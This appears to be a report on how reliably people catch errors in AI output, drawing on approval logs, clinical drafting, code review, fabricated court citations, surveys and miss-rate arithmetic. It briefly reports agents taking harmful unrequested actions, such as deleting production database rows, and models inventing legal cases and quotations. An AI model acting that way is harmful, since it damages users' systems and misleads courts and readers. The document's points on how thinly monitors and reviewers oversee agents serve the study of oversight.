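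Small samples can also show that a failure is not rare. If five of five participants miss an error, the true miss rate is probably at least 55%, since a lower rate would produce this result less than 5% of the time. The 14 misses among 20 physicians rule out a miss rate below about 48% for that error among similar physicians. A hospital that relied on its physicians to catch nine out of ten such errors would have good reason to reconsider, although it could not tell from these data whether they catch half of them or a fifth.

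A study with only a few participants can detect a very large difference. Suppose two groups of six people each test a different interface. If all six miss the error with one interface and only one does with the other, Fisher's test gives p = 0.015. If five miss it with the first and one with the second, p rises to 0.08. Researchers might report that second result as "no significant difference", but the miss rates differ by 67 percentage points, so the result is not evidence that the interfaces work equally well.

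## Records of real use: approvals, edits and errors that got through

Companies that run AI tools can count thousands or even millions of decisions people make in their ordinary work, so small samples are rarely a problem. Their logs usually record whether someone approved an output, what they changed and how long they took, but rarely whether the output was right. Without that information, the companies can't tell how many errors people missed.

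### Permission prompts in Claude Code

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August, according to Anthropic, the rate had risen to 97%, while users rejected 39% of the agent's plans.

Users may be approving requests without reading them, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. Its experiment supports this idea, since paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), only 47.7% of the software practitioners surveyed believed they read permission requests carefully.

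But users may also approve nearly everything because nearly everything is safe. Anthropic thinks most approval prompts are for routine commands. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined almost a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. This evidence is indirect because Claude classified the actions, they did not come from Claude Code's prompts, and users may object even to actions they could undo.

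The same approval rate can occur whether users catch every error or almost none. Suppose users approve 97% of 10,000 actions and reject the other 300, and 100 of the 10,000 are wrong. The rejections could include all 100 wrong actions, for a miss rate of 0%. But users who rejected 300 actions at random would catch only three of the wrong ones on average, for a miss rate of 97%.

An approval rate puts an upper limit on the catch rate if we know how many actions were wrong. If 600 of the 10,000 were wrong, 300 rejections could stop at most half of them. To find out how many were wrong, Anthropic would have to draw a random sample of approved and rejected actions and establish which ones the users had actually wanted. The high rejection rate for plans doesn't show how many errors users catch either, since a user may reject a plan to add a requirement or because they changed their mind.

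The approval rate also leaves out decisions that users no longer make. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. Both should lower the approval rate for the remaining prompts, because they remove routine commands and the users most willing to approve everything. The rate rose anyway, which may be because users increasingly click "approve" out of habit or because the agent makes fewer bad requests.

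People who stop approving individual actions may still supervise the agent in other ways. In Anthropic's study of autonomy, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had run 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they monitor the agent and step in when necessary. However, an interruption, like a rejected prompt, doesn't prove that the user caught an error. When Claude classified the reasons for 500,000 interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

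Anthropic also looked for harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleted rows in a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic filter. This suggests that manual approval lets some harmful actions through, but the 6.3% is not a miss rate, because the analysis did not count harmful actions that users stopped. Users also chose their own settings, so the two groups may have given the agent different work. In the sessions with manual approval, some harmful commands may have run under a rule the user had written earlier.

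### Drafted replies and notes in medicine

Hospital software keeps an audit log, a time-stamped record of what each staff member opens, clicks and changes. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal et al., 2025) used these logs to study how 75 health professionals in New York handled AI-drafted replies to patients between October 2023 and August 2024. The professionals used 19.4% of the drafts. Use rose from 12% to 20% as the hospital refined its instructions to the model.

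A draft counted as "used" here if someone clicked "Start with Draft". NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, which describes the same study, explains that clinicians could also write a reply from scratch or use their usual reply screen. Someone who clicked "Start with Draft" may have rewritten every sentence afterwards, and someone who ignored the draft may have found an error in it, disliked its style or never read it. Style played a part, since physicians preferred shorter drafts and support staff preferred warmer ones. The 19.4% is therefore not an acceptance rate, and we can't assume the other 80.6% of drafts were rejected for errors. The low rate of use does limit the harm from undetected errors, because an error in an unused draft never reaches the patient.

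Time records are also ambiguous. Clinicians took a median of 331 seconds to reply with a draft and 355 seconds without one. They may have saved those 24 seconds by typing less or by reading less carefully, or they may have used drafts mainly for easy messages. HealthDay's *AI-Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages Are Feasible, Usable* (2024) describes an earlier pilot at Stanford with 162 clinicians, in which average use was 20% and the time spent reading and writing did not change.

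*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians in real-world pilots nearly always needed to edit drafts before sending them. But in Biro and colleagues' simulated inbox, many physicians sent faulty drafts without edits. Physicians may take more care with real patients, or they may more often choose not to use drafts they would otherwise have sent unchanged. They can also edit a draft without correcting its errors, as some did in the simulation.

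In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared the drafts and final texts of 200 notes by 73 clinicians at a Californian medical centre. Two commercial tools had drafted sections of the notes from audio of the consultations. A program marked 1,804 insertions, deletions and replacements, which the researchers grouped into 713 edits of one or more sentences. Eight coders then recorded what each edit was about, with moderate agreement (average kappa 0.57).

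| Subject of the edit | Share of the 713 edits |
|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnoses | 25.9% |
| Medical history | 18.9% |
| Social circumstances | 17.8% |
| Patient's name or other personal details | 8.8% |
| Everyday or technical wording | 7.2% |
| Abbreviations | 4.5% |
| Degree of certainty | 4.1% |
| Politeness and empathy | 3.1% |

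The shares add up to more than 100% because one edit could concern several subjects. Clinicians mostly changed clinical content, but an edit about medication did not necessarily correct a mistake. In one example from the coding scheme, a clinician changed the dose of an epilepsy drug from "one pump" to "500 mg", which probably fixed an error. Changing "epilepsy" to "refractory focal epilepsy" adds detail to a diagnosis that may already have been correct. Replacing "pain" with "myalgia" (muscle pain) mainly turns everyday language into medical language. Clinicians also turned long paragraphs into lists and moved information to other parts of the note.

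Guo and colleagues did not check whether the drafts or the final notes were correct, and they had neither the recordings nor the clinicians' reasons for their changes. An edit could therefore be a catch, a false alarm or neither, and some edits may have introduced errors. An unedited draft does not prove a miss, since the draft may have been right. The study also cannot show how often clinicians left drafts unedited, because the researchers selected only notes that contained edits.

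Researchers can calculate a miss rate from logs if they add reference answers, as Zhou and colleagues did for dictated notes. To do the same for AI-drafted notes, they would need the draft, the signed version and the recording of the consultation, including for notes that nobody edited. They would also need another source for facts that nobody mentioned aloud, such as a test result in the patient's file.

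### Code review and reverted changes

Software companies also keep records of what happens after someone accepts a change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their output with AI within a year. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

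Reviewers could not keep up with the number of pull requests, which tripled while the number of reviewers grew only by half, doubling the load per reviewer. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that a person reviewed with a written comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half.

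Yet reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, declined slightly as a share of all pull requests. He and colleagues consider this only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and note that counting reverts leaves out many defects and incidents, as well as code that is hard to maintain. The figures therefore don't show whether the lost human reviews had been catching much, or how well the automated reviews replaced them.

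For an error to lead to a revert, it has to be in the proposed change, get past the reviewers, come to someone's attention later and seem worth undoing. Leaving aside reverts for other reasons, the share of proposed changes that people later revert is

p × m × s × v,

where p is the error prevalence, m the miss rate, s the share of missed errors that somebody notices later and v the share of those that people fix with a revert. If p is 10%, m is 40% and the other two are 50%, people revert 1% of changes. Suppose the AI then makes half as many errors but reviewers miss twice as many of them. The result is still 1%, although the miss rate has risen to 80%.

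Less human review could also lower s, because if fewer people have read the code, fewer may recognise that it caused a later problem. And v depends on how the company works, since engineers can often fix a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one.

Rapid growth in output can also hide a rise in reverts, which He and colleagues call dilution. Suppose the share of changes that people eventually revert rises from 2% to 2.5%, but the number of pull requests grows by a quarter between the original change and the revert. Reverts will still make up 2% of the pull requests at the time.

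The researchers classified pull requests by title and branch name to look for errors that engineers fixed without a revert. They estimated that, with AI use at its April 2026 level, bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for pull requests overall. They could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code. Developers were more likely to submit a bug fix in the same part of the company's code in the week after an AI-written change, but they were also more likely to submit a new feature. The two increases were nearly the same, which suggests that these developers were busier in general. The researchers did not know which files the fixes changed, so they could not link a fix to the error it repaired.

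Written comments have declined similarly in public projects. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, analysed pull requests from 224 organisations with AI projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Between early 2024 and June 2026, human comments per thousand lines fell by 64% for changes with traces of AI use and by 54% for other changes, excluding accounts that submit changes in bulk. People formally reviewed about 80% of the changes without traces of AI use throughout the period. Reviewers may be paying less attention to each line, but longer code with fewer faults would also attract fewer comments per line. Bodkin and colleagues treat such measures only as a guide to where an auditor should look more closely.

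A person's participation in a review can mean little. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 AI-written pull requests on GitHub. Of those with a review, 10% had only human reviewers and 59% had only AI reviewers. However, much of this reflects which projects use AI agents. In projects with both AI-written and human-written pull requests, people took part in reviewing about 30% of the AI-written ones and 31% of the human-written ones, by the paper's counts.

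People's comments differed more than their participation. In those same projects, 26% of human comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. Most of the other comments were classed as "human review", which included detailed criticism but also "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me). Duma and colleagues therefore warn against using review counts to measure human oversight. Review counts can also understate oversight, because a developer may read a change carefully and accept it without leaving a recorded review.

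### Fabrications that people filed or published

Some errors come to light only after a checker has let them through. The best-documented examples are court filings that cite cases a language model has invented. Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher in Paris, maintains a public database of court decisions about such material. He includes a decision if the court found or implied that a party had relied on content invented by generative AI. He leaves out mere allegations, except for some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The database does not try to cover all fake citations.

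The database contained 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By early May 2026 it contained 1,398. Vaquill, a legal technology company, reports that the total had reached 2,184 by 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them from the United States.

The total tripled in under ten months, but this does not show that people became worse at checking. More people may have used AI for legal work, and judges and opposing lawyers may have looked harder for fabrications. Many entries also involve people who represented themselves, so the total is a poor measure of how well lawyers check.

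A separate count by Law360 Canada covers 111 decisions between January 2024 and 10 March 2026 in which Canadian courts and tribunals flagged invented cases. Those decisions mention at least 211 such cases, so the total nearly doubles if one counts invented cases instead of decisions. In 82 of the decisions, the court or tribunal found or presumed that AI was involved, so a count of AI errors also depends on whether the other 29 are included.

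Fabrications can get past judges and arbitrators. Charlotin lists both a prosecutor and a judge as having used AI in a case before the Supreme Court of Georgia in May 2026. The Supreme Court vacated the trial court's order and barred the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months. In Québec, a court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that did not exist.

These errors were probably easy to detect, since anyone who can search case law can find that a case does not exist. The people who filed them probably did not look, so the filings are better evidence that people skip checks than that they check and miss errors. A model's subtle misreading of a real case is harder to spot, both for the person who files it and for the court. The database includes some misrepresented cases, but it is more likely to miss subtle misreadings than invented cases.

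Writers who know that models fabricate do not always check the output. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* reports that the New York Times found several invented or misattributed quotations in *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI reshapes reality. Earlier in 2026, Benj Edwards, a journalist who covered AI, lost his job for publishing AI-invented quotations in an article about an AI agent that had gone rogue.

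These cases show that fabrications can reach the public, but we can't calculate a miss rate from them because nobody knows how many fabrications people removed before filing or publishing. If 5,000 draft filings had contained invented material, the 2,184 known failures would mean that people missed it in about 44% of them; if 500,000 drafts had contained it, the rate would be about 0.4%. Both figures are minimums because some fabrications probably remain undiscovered.

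An AI tool's error rate does not show how often lawyers miss its errors. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, which reported that legal research tools that look up documents before answering still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. But a lawyer may discard an answer, look up its citations or use it only as a starting point, and nobody counts how often each happens. Checking a random sample of court filings would show how many fabrications remain, but to calculate the miss rate, researchers would also need the AI-written drafts from before anyone had checked them.

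## Surveys and interviews: what people say about their checking

Logs show what people clicked, but rarely whether they checked an output first, how they checked it or why they didn't. Researchers can ask about all of this in surveys and interviews, but they can't measure a miss rate that way, because people who miss an error usually don't know they did.

### What the American public reports

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that researchers from Google and the Ad Council Research Institute ran in May 2025 with 1,503 people in the United States. The sample matched the census on age, gender, race or ethnicity, region and household income. About 63% of respondents used generative AI at least rarely.

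Most people knew that generative AI makes mistakes: 70% said this happens sometimes, often or very often, 18% said rarely and 2% said never. Users and non-users gave similar answers. But the odds of saying that it often makes mistakes were about a quarter as high among people who found it very or extremely useful as among people who found it useless. The people most inclined to use it may therefore expect the fewest errors.

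An open-ended question then asked whether respondents check the results and, if so, why and how. It did not define checking or offer a list of answers. The researchers received 951 responses, discarded 61 as irrelevant and sorted the rest:

| Answer | People | Share of usable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Always check | 117 | 13% |
| A general "yes" | 250 | 28% |
| Other answers that amount to checking at least sometimes | 302 | 34% |
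| Rarely check | 52 | 6% |
| A general "no" | 164 | 18% |
| Unclear | 5 | under 1% |

Kelley and colleagues add up the first three rows and report that 75% check at least sometimes. That total combines people who verify everything with people who look something up now and then. One researcher sorted all the answers because the team considered them short and clear enough not to need a second coder, so there is no measure of agreement between coders.

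A quarter of those who gave usable answers said they compare the output with other sources, usually through a search engine or the links in the answer. The true share is probably higher, since people had to think of this method without being prompted. A few said they compare several AI tools or ask an expert. Others said they review the output for grammar, tone or relevance, which would not expose a well-written fabrication.

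About 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. As Kelley and colleagues point out, this fails when the output contains only errors that are hard to spot, such as those in the assertive answers Hosking and colleagues tested.

When people did not check, they often said the task was too unimportant or that checking would defeat the purpose of using AI. Some trusted the output because they believed the AI had access to the whole internet. Others checked at first and stopped once they trusted the answers. Stopping can be sensible if the earlier checks were good, but someone whose checks miss most errors will also conclude that the tool is reliable.

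### Health professionals who draft documents with AI

Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, invited 315 physicians, nurses and public health specialists at a hospital and medical university in Timișoara, Romania, to take a survey between January and March 2026. They analysed 126 responses. Of the respondents, 56 used generative AI at least weekly for clinical documents, mainly referral letters and discharge summaries. Nearly all of these 56 used ChatGPT.

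The questionnaire asked these users what percentage of the AI-generated text they used they had checked "line by line against the source information" before entering it into the patient record. The average answer was 70.3% (95% confidence interval 65.6–75.0%), with a standard deviation of 17.5 points. The paper does not report how many users claimed to check all of the text, but it can have been at most 14 of the 56, or a quarter. With the same average and more answers of 100%, the standard deviation would have been higher.

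Even this wording is ambiguous, because someone who checks the first 70% of every letter would give the same answer as someone who checks seven letters out of ten from start to finish. Few people keep count of how much they check, so the percentages are guesses. Stoiacovici and colleagues also note that users may deliberately concentrate on the passages most likely to be wrong and skim the rest.

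Of the 56 users, 36 (64%) had at some point found a clinically relevant error, which the questionnaire defined as one that could have affected a patient's diagnosis, treatment, follow-up or safety if it had stayed in the text. This is not an error rate, since one error in a thousand drafts is enough for a "yes". It also depends on how well people check. If a share p of drafts contains one such error and a person catches a share H of them, the probability of having found at least one after n drafts is

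1 − (1 − pH)ⁿ.

Suppose 2% of drafts contain an error and two physicians have each used 50 drafts. A physician who catches 80% of errors has a 55% chance of having found at least one, while a physician who catches 10% has about a 10% chance. The less careful physician would probably report never having seen an error, even though both used equally unreliable drafts.

Stoiacovici and colleagues report that users who had found an error said they checked 74% of the text on average, compared with 64% for the others. They see this as consistent with people checking more after an AI has failed them. But people who check more also find more errors, so the difference could arise even if nobody had changed their habits.

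Users who trusted the output more also reported checking less of it (rank correlation −0.31). Part of this correlation comes from the trust scale itself, because two of its five statements are about checking. One is about trusting a drafted discharge summary after a brief read-through. The other is that AI output needs checking word by word, and agreeing with it lowers the trust score. People who check little would tend to score higher on both.

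### Why workplace surveys disagree

In October 2026, TechRadar reported in a headline that barely any workers verify the information AI gives them (Cawley, 2026, *This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem*). Other surveys of workers give very different impressions, and several come from companies that gain publicity from a striking figure. Trade and Industry Development's *More Than a Third of Workers Say They Rarely Check AI Output* (2026) describes a survey by Resume Now, which offers a tool for writing CVs. IT Brief UK covers one by the software company GoTo, and Onrec's *AI mistrust is making work slower not faster* covers one with estimates by the AI company UnlikelyAI. Telangana Today and Euronews (2025) report further figures.

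| Reported in | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Onrec | They spend at least some time each week checking AI output | 99% |
| Telangana Today | They rely on AI at work without verifying its output | 66% |
| Euronews | They have made mistakes at work by using AI without checking the facts | 56% |
| IT Brief UK | They have used AI content that they suspected was poor or wrong | 43% |
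| Trade and Industry Development | They rarely or only occasionally review AI output before using it | 35% |

Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of checking. The 99% in the first row includes everything from a quick sense check to redoing the whole task, as well as ignoring the output. In the Romanian hospital, checking meant comparing each line with the source. A person who glances over every draft would count as a checker in the first survey but should have answered 0% in the second.

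The figures also differ in how often someone has to check, or skip checking, to be counted. Three quarters of the Americans who answered said they check at least sometimes, while two thirds of workers in the global study rely on AI without verifying it. Both results can be true, since most people probably check some outputs and not others. If both figures applied to the same group, and the second included anyone who had ever skipped a check, at least 41% of the group would be counted in both figures.

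Respondents may also overstate good habits. One person told Kelley and colleagues that company policy required checking every response, and employees under such a policy have a reason to say they follow it. Earlier research also found a gap between claimed and actual checking, so claims of careful checking are more likely to be too high than too low. Admissions of lapses are more likely to be too low, which makes it notable that 43% said they had used content even though they suspected something was wrong with it.

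The 56% who admitted to mistakes could report only those that someone had discovered. A workforce that never checks anything might report few mistakes, just as careless physicians report few errors in their drafts. If this figure fell from year to year, it could mean that people check more carefully, that models make fewer errors, or that people discover fewer of the errors.

Some surveys measure opinions about checking instead of behaviour. According to HCAMag's *Less than 1 in 5 workers trust AI without human oversight*, 70% of 1,000 American workers who use AI defined reliable AI as AI combined with human review. Someone can hold this view and still send a draft without reading it, perhaps because they expect a colleague to review it.

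### Watching researchers at work

In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) observed 16 academic researchers from fields including law, finance, psychology and health. Each spent half an hour on a task they had already planned to do with a language model, such as finding literature or summarising a paper. They used the tool of their choice, mostly ChatGPT, and thought aloud while an observer watched their screen. They learned only in the short interview afterwards that the study was about verification, so they had less reason to check more than usual while being watched.

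Participants often started checking because something clashed with what they knew. One noticed that the model had merged two items from a list in the source. Another thought a summary did not sound like the paper's authors. Bold claims without a reference also prompted checks, as did earlier experiences with invented references. Prior knowledge could also discourage checking, because some participants accepted an answer once they recognised an author or concept in it.

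The convincing form of an answer could also reassure people. Models often began by paraphrasing the request, which made it seem that the rest of the answer would address it. When the later paragraphs or the cited papers were about something else, some participants first reread their own requests, assuming the mistake was theirs.

Six participants reported inaccuracies but accepted them without looking further. One saw that the model had named the wrong version of GPT-4 and decided that the error did not matter for the task. Scoring against a strict reference answer would count this as a miss, although the participant had noticed the error and made a reasonable decision.

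When participants did check, they often left the tool and used a search engine, a digital library or the original paper. Several of their strategies failed:

| Strategy | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Asking the model for sources | One participant asked three times and received fabricated references and the same two links again |
| Opening the links in an answer | Two participants reached outdated or unrelated pages |
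| Searching a paper for the model's wording | The model had rephrased the passage, so the search found nothing |
| Asking the model a narrower question | One participant got the information, but another remained confused and turned to a familiar paper |
| Relying on a label in a research database | The database wrongly called a paper a systematic review, and the participant discarded it |

The last failure was a false alarm. The chatbot had correctly called the paper a study, but the participant distrusted it and believed the faulty label. Comparing an answer with a second source helps only if that source is more reliable, or at least makes different mistakes. For the same reason, agreement between two language models is weak confirmation, although some participants used it.

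Watching these people showed habits that a survey would have missed. One participant checked one of four quotations, found it accurate and accepted the other three. This person could truthfully have said in a survey that they check quotations. Nine participants said they did not trust language models but used them anyway because they were useful, so a low trust rating would not have shown how much they relied on the output.

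Six participants put off checking until they needed the information for a paper, a thesis or another piece of work. That may be efficient, since much of what a researcher reads never ends up in a publication. But Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that the later check may never happen, and a half-hour session could not show whether it did. Even people who do check later may already have built further ideas on the unverified answer.

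Visani Scozzi and colleagues note that their observations missed most quick decisions not to verify, because participants did not voice them. The researchers had also chosen tasks that offered opportunities for verification, and speaking to an observer may have made participants more careful than usual. The study had no reference answers, so it shows how checks begin and fail but not how many errors participants missed.

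### The cost of checking and the decision to stop

People who use AI to save time feel that they lose time checking its output. More than three quarters of respondents in the GoTo survey said that AI-produced work takes longer to review than human work, according to IT Brief UK. In the survey described by Onrec, decision-makers estimated that employees spend 2 hours 41 minutes a week using AI tools and another 2 hours 30 minutes checking or redoing the results. These figures are managers' guesses about other people's time, and they don't show whether AI saves time overall, which depends on how long the same work would take without it.

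The Romanian health professionals estimated that AI saved them 26 minutes of documentation a day. They rated their documentation burden 4.8 points lower on a 100-point scale than similar colleagues who did not regularly use AI, but the estimate was imprecise and the difference was not significant (interval from 12.1 points lower to 2.6 higher). Stoiacovici and colleagues suggest that checking and editing may take up part of the time saved.

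Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering at the Georgia Institute of Technology, calls this the verification burden. Wilkins (2026), in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors*, links the term to a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Information Systems and quotes Feigh, who attributes the burden to having to regain control over partly delegated work while remaining responsible for the result. Wilkins concludes that AI is more trouble than it is worth, but the burden alone does not establish that.

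Feigh also observes that people usually know when something they are writing is finished, whereas it is much less clear when to stop checking. The checker does not know whether there is an error, where it might be or what it would look like. A simple calculation shows why this is difficult. Let p be the probability that a document contains an error and m the probability that one reading misses it. If k readings have found nothing, and each had the same independent chance of finding the error, the probability that an error remains is

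pmᵏ / (pmᵏ + 1 − p).

For a document with a 20% chance of containing an error, the result depends heavily on the reader:

| Readings that found nothing | Error remains if each reading misses 50% | Error remains if each reading misses 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 11% | 17% |
| 2 | 6% | 14% |
| 3 | 3% | 11% |

After both checkers have read the document three times and found nothing, the better one has good reason to stop, but the other still faces a risk of one in nine. Most people don't know their own miss rate, so they can't tell which column applies to them. Rereading also helps less than the table suggests, because a person who found a false statement plausible the first time will probably find it plausible again. Comparing the document with a source is more likely to give them a fresh chance of finding the error.

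Some respondents in the American survey asked for the information they would need to make this decision: how often AI is wrong, which subjects it handles more reliably and how to check its answers quickly. Kelley and colleagues also had people mark the parts of sample notices that they liked or disliked. Reminders to verify the results did well and general warnings that AI makes mistakes did poorly, but some respondents wanted the reminders to explain how to check.

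## From a study's error rate to real practice

An error can get past a person in two ways. The person may never check the output, or may check it and fail to find the error. The catch rate in everyday work is therefore a product of two shares:

catch rate = share of wrong outputs that people check × share of those in which they find the error.

If people check 40% of wrong outputs and find the error in 60% of those they check, they catch 24% of all wrong outputs (0.4 × 0.6) and miss 76%. Someone who knew only the 60% from an experiment would expect them to miss 40%.

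In most user studies, checking is the task, so participants check all or nearly all outputs. Wen and colleagues paid evaluators for their verdicts, and Irons and colleagues excluded responses from people who had not opened the supporting information. Results from these studies estimate how often a check succeeds. In Biro and colleagues' simulated inbox, however, physicians could send a draft without reading it, and Anthropic's testers could approve a command without looking at it. The miss rates from those two experiments already include some skipped checks, so multiplying their catch rates by a 40% checking rate would count skipped checks twice.

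How much people check outside experiments is less certain. In the survey by Stoiacovici and colleagues, health professionals said they verified about 70% of AI-drafted text line by line. If they caught 60% of the errors in the text they checked, they would catch 42% of all errors. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) estimate from AI companies' own reports that people review less than 0.01% of what AI agents do at those companies. At Anthropic, automatic monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and people read about 50 of them.

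The monitors pick out suspicious activity, so a wrong output is probably more likely than a right one to reach a person. If so, people see more than 0.01% of the errors. The formula uses the share of wrong outputs that people check, which cannot be calculated from a count of completed checks alone.

Ordinary users also direct their checks at whatever looks suspicious, so they are less likely to check outputs with subtle errors, and less likely to find the errors when they do. Suppose people check 60% of outputs with obvious errors and find 80% of the errors in the ones they check, but check only 20% of outputs with subtle errors and find 30% of the errors in those. They would catch 48% of the obvious errors and 6% of the subtle ones.

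### How the mix of errors changes the miss rate

Even if people check everything, the share of errors they miss depends on the mix of errors they see. If they miss 20% of obvious errors and 70% of subtle ones, they miss 45% overall when the two types are equally common (0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 70%). When nine in ten errors are subtle, they miss 65% (0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 70%), even though they are just as good at checking. Readers can redo this calculation for a different mix only if a study reports the miss rate for each type of error, not just the average.

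*Artificial Intelligence in Medical Writing*, an opinion article built around one small experiment, argues that as models improve, they may stop making obvious errors but produce ones that are harder to recognise. Subtle errors can still matter. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that people reviewing the steps of a computer-using agent missed small errors that had a large effect on the result.

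The miss rate can rise even as fewer errors get through. If an older model makes 100 errors in 1,000 outputs, half of them obvious, and people miss 45, the miss rate is 45%. If a newer model makes only 20 errors in 1,000 outputs, 18 of them subtle, and people miss 13, the miss rate rises to 65%, but the number of errors in the accepted work falls from 45 to 13.

### Other differences between studies and work

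People probably check more carefully when they know that researchers are watching, so studies tend to overstate how often people catch errors in practice. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Miyazaki in which filming people during a visual search improved their detection. The effect may be smaller when participants don't know what the researchers are measuring, as in Anthropic's experiment.

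Participants with nothing to lose may put in less effort, which would make a study understate how often people catch errors in real work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four others. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The four without such evidence all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. But those experts also knew more, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from motivation.

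Low stakes can also make people more suspicious, because a false alarm has no consequences. In *Radiologists’ Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, five radiologists reading mammograms in a laboratory wanted to recall between 18.5% and 34% of cases for further tests, compared with the usual target in Australian practice of 10% for a first screening. The radiologists knew that no patient would be recalled, and may have expected more abnormalities than usual. A study under such conditions would probably overstate how often people catch errors and how often they raise false alarms.

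**Familiarity with the case.** Professionals usually know more about their own cases than a study tells them, so a study may understate their catch rate. *The "laboratory" effect* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2008) compared nine radiologists' readings of mammograms in the clinic with their later readings of the same mammograms in a laboratory, where they lacked the patients' clinical histories and earlier images. The radiologists performed significantly better in the clinic and differed less from one another, though higher stakes there could also have contributed. For people who ask a chatbot about a subject they don't know, a study may instead overstate the catch rate, since many experiments give participants a source that they would otherwise have to find.

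Pakull and colleagues write that reviewers do worse under real workflow pressure, although they did not measure this. If so, an unhurried study overstates how many errors reviewers catch in practice. But some experiments allow less time than people have at work. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had three minutes per reading question, while a lawyer may have an afternoon to check a brief. The time available per output is therefore a better guide to how well a study's error rate applies in practice than whether the study took place in a laboratory or an office.

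**Session length.** A half-hour study will probably overstate the catch rate of someone who approves outputs all day, as the decline among Anthropic's testers suggests. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021) analysed session length in live work in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, using 2.9 million mammogram readings in Norway. They sorted misses and false alarms by position in the batch and adjusted for the time of day, the weekday and differences between radiologists. Companies could analyse approval logs the same way if they had reference answers.

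People in a short experiment often still have the skills they acquired by working without AI, and they may later lose some of them. In a colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, cited by Gan and Gan, doctors working without AI found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of procedures before hospitals introduced AI assistance and in 22.4% afterwards. A change in patients or effort could explain part of the fall, but the result is a reason to test people again after they have used a tool for some time.

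Experiments that used older models, or had errors in half of the outputs, probably overstate how well people check the output of current models. Errors are now rarer, and people are more likely to miss errors when they are rare (the prevalence effect). The remaining errors may also be harder to see.

Together, these differences suggest that busy users of a chatbot or coding agent catch fewer errors than attentive evaluators do in experiments. For professionals working on their own cases, better knowledge and higher stakes could outweigh the pressures of the job, so experiments could either overestimate or underestimate how many errors these professionals catch.

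### When the checker also logs the errors

A trial in a real workplace avoids many of these problems, but it can't count the errors that checkers miss if the checkers are the only people who record errors. *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)* (Pelizzari, Savardi and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan for such a trial with 200 patients at a hospital in Brescia, Italy. Data collection began in May 2026. Language models use each patient's discharge report and a recording of the discharge conversation to write a plain-language document that accompanies the report.

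The treating physician classifies each document as suitable, suitable with minor corrections or not suitable. The physician then fills in a form listing any errors in seven categories, including omissions and hallucinations, and rates their severity from 1 to 5. Patients receive only documents that the physician has approved.

Errors that physicians overlook never enter the log. If the log contains 30 errors, the documents may have contained 30 and physicians caught them all, or they may have contained 100 and physicians caught 30%. Less careful checking would make the language model look better, because physicians would record fewer errors and classify more documents as suitable.

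The planned outcomes do not include a miss rate. The main outcome is physicians' ratings of the documents' quality and safety, which depend on whether the physicians notice the errors. Pelizzari and colleagues also plan a second assessment of quality and safety, in which experts who did not do the original checking will review a sample after about 30%, 60% and 100% of the planned documents. This review could also reveal errors the physicians missed if the experts listed errors without seeing the physician's form and the researchers then compared the list with the form.

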